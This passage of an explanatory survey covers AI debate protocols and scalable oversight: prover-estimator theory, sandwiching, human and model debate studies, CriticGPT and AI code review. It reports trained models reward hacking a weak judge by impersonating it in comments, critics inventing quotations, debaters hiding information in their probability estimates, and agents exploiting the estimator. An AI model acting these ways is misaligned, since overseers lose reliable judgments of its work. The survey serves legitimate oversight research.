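The first theoretical reply came from researchers at Google DeepMind. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. It treats human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge need only limited effort.

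The essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of a researcher who asks an AI whether caffeine helps college students learn. She tells it to find the relevant studies, drop those with clear flaws in their methods and analyse the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgment, and the AI may have to predict thousands of such decisions. The protocol has three steps:

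1. Alice writes out every step of the work, including her prediction of what a person would say at each point.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks only at that step, asking a person at most one question, and decides who is right.

If the work takes T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, while the number of questions put to people stays constant as T grows. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so Bob can find any error by reading through it.

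People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to cover this. Alice now states the probability that a person would say yes, and Bob can dispute her figure. The judge settles the dispute by asking people repeatedly. The guarantee requires that changing these probabilities by some amount changes the outcome's probability by at most K times as much. The number of questions is constant but can still be enormous. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with a formula that calls for more than ten million judgments of one disputed step even when K is 1. The proof doesn't try to keep this number small, but the figure shows how far the theorem is from a number of judgments that would be practical to collect.

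A bigger limitation is that Alice must write the full argument. During training, an AI may pick up shortcuts that let it solve a problem in a few steps, none of which a person can judge. A version a person could judge might be as long as all the text the AI trained on. If Alice instead writes the short version and expands only the step that Bob disputes, Bob has to know which of the short steps is wrong, and obfuscated arguments are possible again. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test Alice on related problems in which he has planted a solution, to find out whether she can solve that kind of problem. This works in some cases but not others.

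### Putting probabilities on the parts

In 2025 a new protocol shifted the work of finding errors from Bob to Alice. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, outlines the protocol. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the full theory, as corrected in July 2026.

Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each one but doesn't have to say which is false. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that claim down in turn, until the pieces are simple enough for a person to judge. In each round she earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his earlier one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, human judgment replaces this comparison.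 Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest Alice who catches Bob's error in a late round gains more than she lost earlier.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of ten ranges, and both debaters know that exactly one range contains the smallest factor but not which one. Bob gives each range a 10% chance of containing it. He can say that Alice's overall claim is false and still, without contradiction, give each of its parts a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a range and bets that it contains no factor, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, which averages to zero. To profit, she would have to know more than Bob about where the factor is. In the older game, a dishonest debater could win with an argument whose flaw nobody could find, but in this one such an argument earns her almost nothing.

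Now suppose the number really is prime and Alice honestly claims that none of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob can report the same 10% doubt about each range. Each doubt is only slightly wrong, but together they let him deny a true conclusion with little penalty. So to guarantee that an honest Alice does well, the theory requires her argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. If ten claims must all be true, ρ is 10, because ten 10% risks can add up to a 100% chance that at least one claim is false.

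Arguments based on many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to turn out wrong to overturn the majority. This gives ρ = 4, whether there are thirty studies or three thousand.

The theory guarantees that Alice can secure a positive reward by being honest, whatever Bob does, if she can find a stable way to split the problem and knows the answer to every part. It also guarantees that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob can limit her reward using not much more computation than she does, even if her argument is unstable and neither of them can answer its parts. The protocol rejects honest arguments that are unstable, so it loses completeness rather than soundness, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safe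 way to fail.

These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so a judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The computation Bob needs also grows very quickly with the number of parts in each split. With ten parts, one factor in the bound is about a billion, so splits would have to be small in practice. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers at every step, so a developer couldn't run it and would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

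The theory has changed since 2025. The first version defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error. The 2025 post also described a proof that stable arguments exist whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence. The corrected paper doesn't include that result, and it is still unknown how often real questions have stable arguments.

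### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had led the human debates with Christiano, wrote the most detailed comment on the 2025 post. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and believed the authors would change it, though the July 2026 version still has it. Geoffrey Irving replied that he agreed, and that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect the problem, so researchers had not done enough work on it.

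Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on related questions, asked Barnes to explain. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should find it significant news that they threaten only completeness. He also wondered whether she thought that proving only that a suitable Bob exists was too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. She said the 2020 post was about how to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and nothing in it ruled out that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in that post.

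Barnes's point seems right, and neither Irving nor the 2025 post disputes it. The post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. A judge who rejects every long, fragile argument is hard to deceive but can't learn from a long, correct proof. When Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim that might lack a stable argument, Barnes pointed to any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. She would like a protocol that identifies when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a step is sound, even in a long proof, and such a protocol would let the judge benefit from that ability.

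Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have similar knowledge and ability, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against. Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as a tendency to believe cheerful claims. Irving agreed that this could break the method, because debate only speeds up a process of human judgment that might itself be unsafe. He gave automated safety research as a worrying example, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

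### The limit of random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), by some of the same researchers, gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice again breaks up her claim and says which parts are true. Bob can object that her argument depends too delicately on its parts, and she loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks one part at random, with carefully chosen odds, and the debate continues on that part.

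Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on some question support her claim, but most do not. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be false examples, so checking one of them at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false example. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one false example would reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him reject that argument as too sensitive to a single error.

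The chance of catching a lie falls with every level of splitting. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it is at least 1 in 1,024 per debate, so a developer would have to run thousands of debates to be reasonably sure of catching a lie. By comparison, an exhaustive check would cover about 9.5 billion endpoints if each claim had 99 parts. The guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. That should make training easier than in prover–estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

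Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems while treating human judgment as a black box. This makes part of Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion precise. They had thought that a judge could trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, and here Bob only chooses good odds for a random check. Li and colleagues also discuss a July 2026 paper by Chen, Kalai and Xi, *How to Avoid Debate*, which removes the second debater. A single prover can convince the judge in some cases, for instance when the result would still hold if a small fraction of the human judgments it relies on were wrong.

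### Honest debaters and trained debaters

A debate may be unsafe even if its verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can usually win honestly in several ways, depending on which true claims she presents, how she frames them and in what order. They studied doubly-efficient debate with a debater who shades her probability estimates, by amounts too small to lose her the debate, to convey information about something unrelated to the question. Each round reveals little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest also checking for persistent bias across rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work.

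The theory also leaves largely open whether models will learn to play these games well. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who must learn from verdicts what will convince the judge. The paper constructs cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers but cooperating debaters do after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also do disproportionate harm. If the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label giving the answer after each guess, the error rate can instead settle close to the rate of wrong labels.

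In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained AI agents on prover–estimator games and found that the agents didn't settle into honest play. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, while others exchanged messages with no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that even when rewards make honesty the best strategy in theory, gradient-based training, the usual way of adjusting a neural network, may not reach it.

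## What happened when weaker judges were tested against stronger models?

Any test of these methods needs ground truth, which the tasks they are meant for usually lack. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, suggested testing them on a task that a model can do better than one group of people but worse than another. The less capable group would try to get reliable work out of the model, and the more capable group would score the result. Cotra called this *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

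### Non-experts supervise, experts score

Cotra's main example was medical advice from GPT-3. The model had acquired a lot of medical knowledge from its training text, but it had been trained only to continue a passage plausibly, so it might answer a question about symptoms as a random internet user would. The challenge was for people without medical training to get the best advice the model could give. Doctors would score the advice at the end but could not give corrections, examples or hints before then. This restriction was there because doctors' help would make it possible to simply train the model on good advice, and no such help will exist once a model has more medical knowledge than any doctor.

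The shop owner would use the AI's help to decide whether her bookkeeping program works, and an experienced programmer would then check her verdict. If she had approved the program with the refund error, the researchers would learn of the mistake that afternoon, long before the tax office found it.

Cotra thought that methods which helped less capable people match experts would probably keep working when a model became slightly better than the best experts, especially if they had already worked in several fields and for people of differing ability. A sandwiching experiment can't test whether the methods keep working at that point, because it needs experts who are still ahead of the model.

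John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the most likely failure was a system whose answers look good to its supervisors without being good. He compared the supervisors to a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know what she wants, so she usually gets a much worse contract than she would if she were a legal expert herself. He argued that people have faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. Cotra agreed that answers that only looked good were a major problem and that the experts had to stay out of training completely, which she wished she had stressed more. She accepted that sandwiching might be hard without new ideas, but expected that attempting it would help researchers find them.

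Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commented on Cotra's draft. Yudkowsky saw some value in testing whether a method stops a system from fooling gullible people while less gullible people can still check the answers. He added that the check works only if researchers don't try too many times or use too capable a system. But both cared more about finding out what happens inside a model than about better ways to shape its behavior from outside. Cotra replied that there was room for both, though she doubted that neuroscience-like tools would work on a model whose concepts people don't share. She conceded that her proposed projects were not designed to expose a model that behaves well only because it knows it is in training.

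### People with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2022. They gave people a chat assistant built by Anthropic and asked them to answer multiple-choice questions, using it however they liked. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

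| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Human experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants did better than the model alone because they learned when to distrust it. On the exam questions, they came to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time so that earlier replies could not influence later ones. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the text.

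The experiment was easier than Cotra's proposal in several ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked, which real supervisors of a superhuman model could not do. The researchers also used existing answer keys instead of experts. They dropped one of the five participants in each task because that person had scored far above the others without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories), which left nothing for the model to add. The help also made people overconfident. When the remaining four participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

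This assistant made mistakes, but nobody had told it to deceive. Debate experiments are a harder test because one side in every debate argues for a wrong answer.

### Debates about a story

A commenter on Cotra's proposal had pointed out that an easy way to create non-experts is to deny capable people time or information. Most of the debate experiments did this with QuALITY stories. The judge chose between two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

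In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read stories and argue for assigned answers to questions about them, using up to three quotations as support. Crowd workers then answered the questions with only 90 seconds to look at the story. Seeing the quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Nearly a quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they had never trusted the arguments or had stopped trusting them.

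The writers had worked independently, so nobody had rebutted the false arguments. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added written rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per decision. Judges chose correctly 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% of the time without either, a difference that could be due to chance.

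The first clear success came when the judge could not open the story and the debaters could respond to each other. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team. The debaters had the whole story and could show the judge short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. The comparison was *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert, who argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

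When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, often repeated itself, and rarely misled judges. When it acted as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

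Accuracy alone makes these results look better than they were. Michael and colleagues also gave each judge a score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. The average score was −0.89 for human debates, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where the average judge would have scored better by answering 50% at the start than by using the experts' help.

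### Stronger debaters and other tasks

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions.

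Khan and colleagues also rated debaters' persuasiveness on the Elo scale used in chess. Debaters got higher ratings when arguing for correct answers, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. More persuasive debaters therefore made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This is the best early evidence for debate's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when quotations from a text can expose the lie.

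*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. The judges were weaker models than the debater, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. They could see the whole problem. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but on these tasks it gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

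Earlier experiments had used people or models following instructions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) returned to the hidden stories and trained a model to win debates against itself. The model judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. On the harder questions, it was right 65.7% of the time with debate and 56.7% with a single consultant.

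| Experiment | Judge | What the judge could see | Debate | Consultancy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | Story for 90 seconds, with quotations | 68–72%* | – | 72–74%* |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | Story for up to 5 minutes, with quotations | 72% | – | 75% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Quotations only | 84% | 74% | – |
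| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | Quotations only | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Quotations only | 88% | 78% | 60%† |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Quotations only | 76% | 54% | 48%† |
| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | Models | The whole problem | Little or no better than neither | Generally below debate | – |
| Arnesen and colleagues, easier questions | Model | Quotations only | 82.5% | 73.5% | – |
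| Arnesen and colleagues, harder questions | Model | Quotations only | 65.7% | 56.7% | – |

*Range across three groups of questions. †Question and answers only, without quotations.

### Why the results differ

Debate did best where the judge lacked a text that the debaters had. An honest debater can often settle a dispute there by quoting the right passage, so some of the benefit may come from finding evidence rather than from testing arguments. The one-turn experiment is consistent with this, since quotations helped judges and arguments added nothing. But quotations can't explain the whole benefit, because Michael and colleagues' human consultants quoted more per round than their debaters did, and judges still did worse with consultants. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't.

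A judge who is weaker because she can't follow the mathematics, by contrast, already has all the evidence, but she can't tell from any extract which side is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found little benefit in this kind of case, which is closer to that of the shop owner with her twenty thousand lines of code.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the task. A consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time because the experimenter tells it to, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. If a model instead gave its own best answer and was right on 90% of the questions, a judge who always believed it would score 90%. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore doesn't show that debate beats asking a model for its best answer. Michael and colleagues chose consultancy as a worst case, to represent a model that has learned to say whatever wins approval. Results against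 consultancy matter more if one thinks such a model is likely.

Arnesen and colleagues included a more demanding comparison, *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant replies to the other. Judges scored 82.2% on the easier questions, almost the same as with debate, and 62.0% on the harder ones. So most of debate's nine-point lead over a single consultant came from hearing both sides. The debaters' replies to each other added almost nothing on the easier questions and nearly four points on the harder ones.

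A test with prompted debaters can be misleading in either direction, because GPT-4 might have helped more if it had been better at finding evidence, or fooled more judges if it had been better at lying.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the story experiments knew nothing about the fictional events beforehand, but people usually come to real questions with beliefs, some of them false. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

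Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study, with 507 people and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. The questions covered little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone might think supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed, then read a debate about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

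The improvement is real, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. The two groups also started ten points apart, and with roughly a hundred people in each condition, the nine-point gap between their final scores could be chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave better results, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

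Carro and colleagues found no such consistent benefit for AI judges. When they did not alter the models' prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, did not significantly change the accuracy of four other commercial models, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The commercial models already knew most of the answers, so there were few errors for debate to correct. Even so, we can't assume that results from human judges will hold in training where a model is the judge.

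### Predicting when debate will help

By 2025 researchers were trying to compare oversight methods on a common scale. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how Sudhir and colleagues criticised consultancy with assigned answers as a benchmark and proposed measuring how strongly a method rewards truth over deception. This measure is closer to what matters in training than the judge's accuracy, since a judge can be right fairly often under a method that gives the model little reason to be honest.

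In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system grows. They used four games: debate, the party game Mafia (in which players try to identify hidden enemies), a search for planted flaws in code, and a wargame. They also estimated the chances of success for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in Elo ratings. But all four success rates fell as the supervised system became stronger. A developer also can't tell from a ranking of games whether debate will help a particular judge.

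Elasky and colleagues tested a version of debate in which one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an assigned answer, and the judge can see the whole problem. They scored the judge across five pairs of models using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

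In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. The judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of checking it. One such judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in 16–31% with a critic present.

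A developer could measure both conditions before relying on debate. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs, and the two conditions were always present or absent together, so they can't tell whether one matters more or both simply reflect more capable models. They also found that further exchanges after the critic's opening statement hardly changed the verdict. Adding a second consultant in the programming tests didn't close the gap with debate, so the benefit came from an independent check rather than more argument.

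### Training against a weaker judge

A judge that does well in such tests may do much worse once a model is trained to win its approval, as happened with Wen and colleagues' evaluators. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct and did not change during training. The main model was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems at first, but soon became better.

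When the model trained without a critic, the judge approved more and more of its solutions while their accuracy fell. The model learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained these comments when training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the impersonation did not appear late in training. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the model trained directly on correct answers. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but accuracy then held steady instead of falling. That stability matters because a developer without correct answers to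 check against can't tell when to stop training.

The researchers had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words to get this result. Without a limit, it won on almost every problem by writing long objections that convinced the judge. Even with the limit, a critic facing a deliberately weakened judge invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy, though the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

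Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic on the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately when they rewarded it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too erratic.

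## How did critiques and step-by-step marking change what the judge does?

An AI critic writes a *critique*, a statement of a flaw in an answer, and the judge decides whether the flaw is real. The shop owner might learn from a critique that her program books a January refund for a December sale in the wrong tax year. She could not have found this in twenty thousand lines of code, but she can check it by entering such a refund. In debate, another AI also criticises the critique. From 2022, researchers tested critiques without the debate. They also tested having the judge mark a solution one step at a time, which likewise gives her a smaller job.

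### Finding flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI both to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

In the main experiment, people listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws without taking much longer. On summaries written by the model, people working alone found something wrong 54% of the time, while people with critiques did so 78% of the time.

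A longer list could just mean that people accept whatever the model suggests, so the researchers asked some writers to plant a hard-to-spot flaw in a summary and record it. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers also judged whether the other critiques were valid, and accepted 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made without. So the extra critiques were about as good as the rest, though many concerned minor faults. The task was fairly easy and took people ten minutes at most, so the result may not carry over to work they can't judge at all.

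Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but they were also better at criticising their own flawed summaries. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model can find a mistake it has just made because recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.

### Recognising a bad answer without being able to explain it

A critic is useful only if it can explain the flaws it detects. If a model gives the bookkeeping program a low score but can't point to the refunds as the problem, the shop owner has to take the score on trust. Saunders and colleagues measured how often a model detects flaws it can't explain by comparing the quality of answers obtained in three ways.

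| Ability | How the experimenters obtained the answer |
|---|---|
| Generating (G) | The model writes one answer |
| Discriminating (D) | The model writes two answers and picks the one it rates less likely to be flawed |
| Critiquing (C) | The model writes two answers and criticises both, and a person picks the one with the less serious valid critique |

The differences between these scores are the *generator–discriminator–critique gaps*. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good. When the model chooses between two of its answers, 70% of the chosen answers are good, and when a person chooses using the model's critiques, 65% are. The generator–discriminator gap (D − G) is then 10 points, which is how much the model could improve its answers by using its own judgment. The generator–critique gap (C − G) is 5 points, which is the improvement available to a person who reads the critiques. The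 remaining 5 points are the discriminator–critique gap (D − C), the part of the model's judgment that its critiques don't convey to the person.

For summaries, this last gap was positive and stayed about the same across five models of increasing ability. Larger models wrote better critiques, but they also got better at recognising bad answers, so they could still detect some problems that their critiques didn't convey to the judge. This matters for oversight because a person can check a critique, but a developer who trains on the model's own ratings has to trust them.

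The gap is an imperfect measure of hidden knowledge. A model may recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries often have flaws without having noticed any particular flaw, which makes the gap too large. The gap can also be too small, because a person throws out invalid critiques and the model can benefit from unsure guesses that turn out right. The models scored higher at critiquing than at discriminating when they added six-digit numbers or answered reading questions, but lower on a logic puzzle that involves finding values to satisfy a list of conditions. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gaps depend on the task, and expected them to be harder to close on realistic tasks.

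### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied critiques to the code that ChatGPT writes for its users. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained on people's ratings of its critiques. Raters can struggle to tell whether an obscure complaint about a program is right, so the researchers had them create the bugs first. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code, described it, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the code, knowing which bug they should mention.

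The researchers tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural bugs that an earlier reviewer had caught. Both samples are skewed. The inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe, but differed from the mistakes a model makes by itself. The natural bugs included only those a person could find.

On inserted bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and sometimes because they didn't know a particular software library. For natural bugs, the reported preference rate is 63%, but OpenAI's two accounts differ on what it compares. The paper's abstract gives it as the preference for model critiques over human ones, while *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives it as the preference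 for CriticGPT over ordinary ChatGPT.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial issues much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by searching for longer or shorter critiques, but didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

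People who worked with CriticGPT caught more problems than people working alone and reported fewer false ones than CriticGPT alone, but they were no more thorough than CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments and seldom added their own, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms. This is a much smaller job than reviewing the program, and a person may still be able to do it when the program is too difficult for her to review.

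The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem, but it shows that the critic could direct people to errors in data already in use.

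McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the improved reviews would write better code, because the experiment would have cost too much. They warned that critics might introduce biases that training could amplify. In a later example of such a bias, a critic persuaded Kenton and colleagues' judge with long objections.

### AI code review in everyday use

By late 2025 an AI reviewed every *pull request* (a proposed change to a codebase) at OpenAI. Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, introduced the system in a talk as "scalable oversight in practice". Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code, so it can notice when a change breaks something in another file.

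Developers stop reading a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues therefore wanted each comment to be worth its cost:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a missed bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing another 10 minutes. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. One with a 10% chance saves 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, a net loss, so the reviewer should leave it out. During training, by contrast, an automatic check that scores a model's code should catch as many errors as possible, since no developer has to read its false alarms. The team therefore treats the training check and the reviewer it gives to developers as separate tools.

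The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Authors change their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it might learn to get around its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues cannot measure this directly and rely on comparisons such as the one between these two rates, which they find reassuring. A less reassuring result is that when they gave the reviewer less computation, its ability to find known bugs declined faster for AI-written code than for human-written code.

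Anthropic uses a similar system on nearly all its pull requests. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The system flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. A person still has to approve each change. The low rate of rejected findings is encouraging, but engineers may not mark every mistake, and the rate doesn't measure how many bugs the system missed.

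Results from open-source projects are less favourable. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. The adopted AI suggestions tended to make the code longer and more complex. Between 85% and 87% of the reviews started by an AI ended after its first comment.

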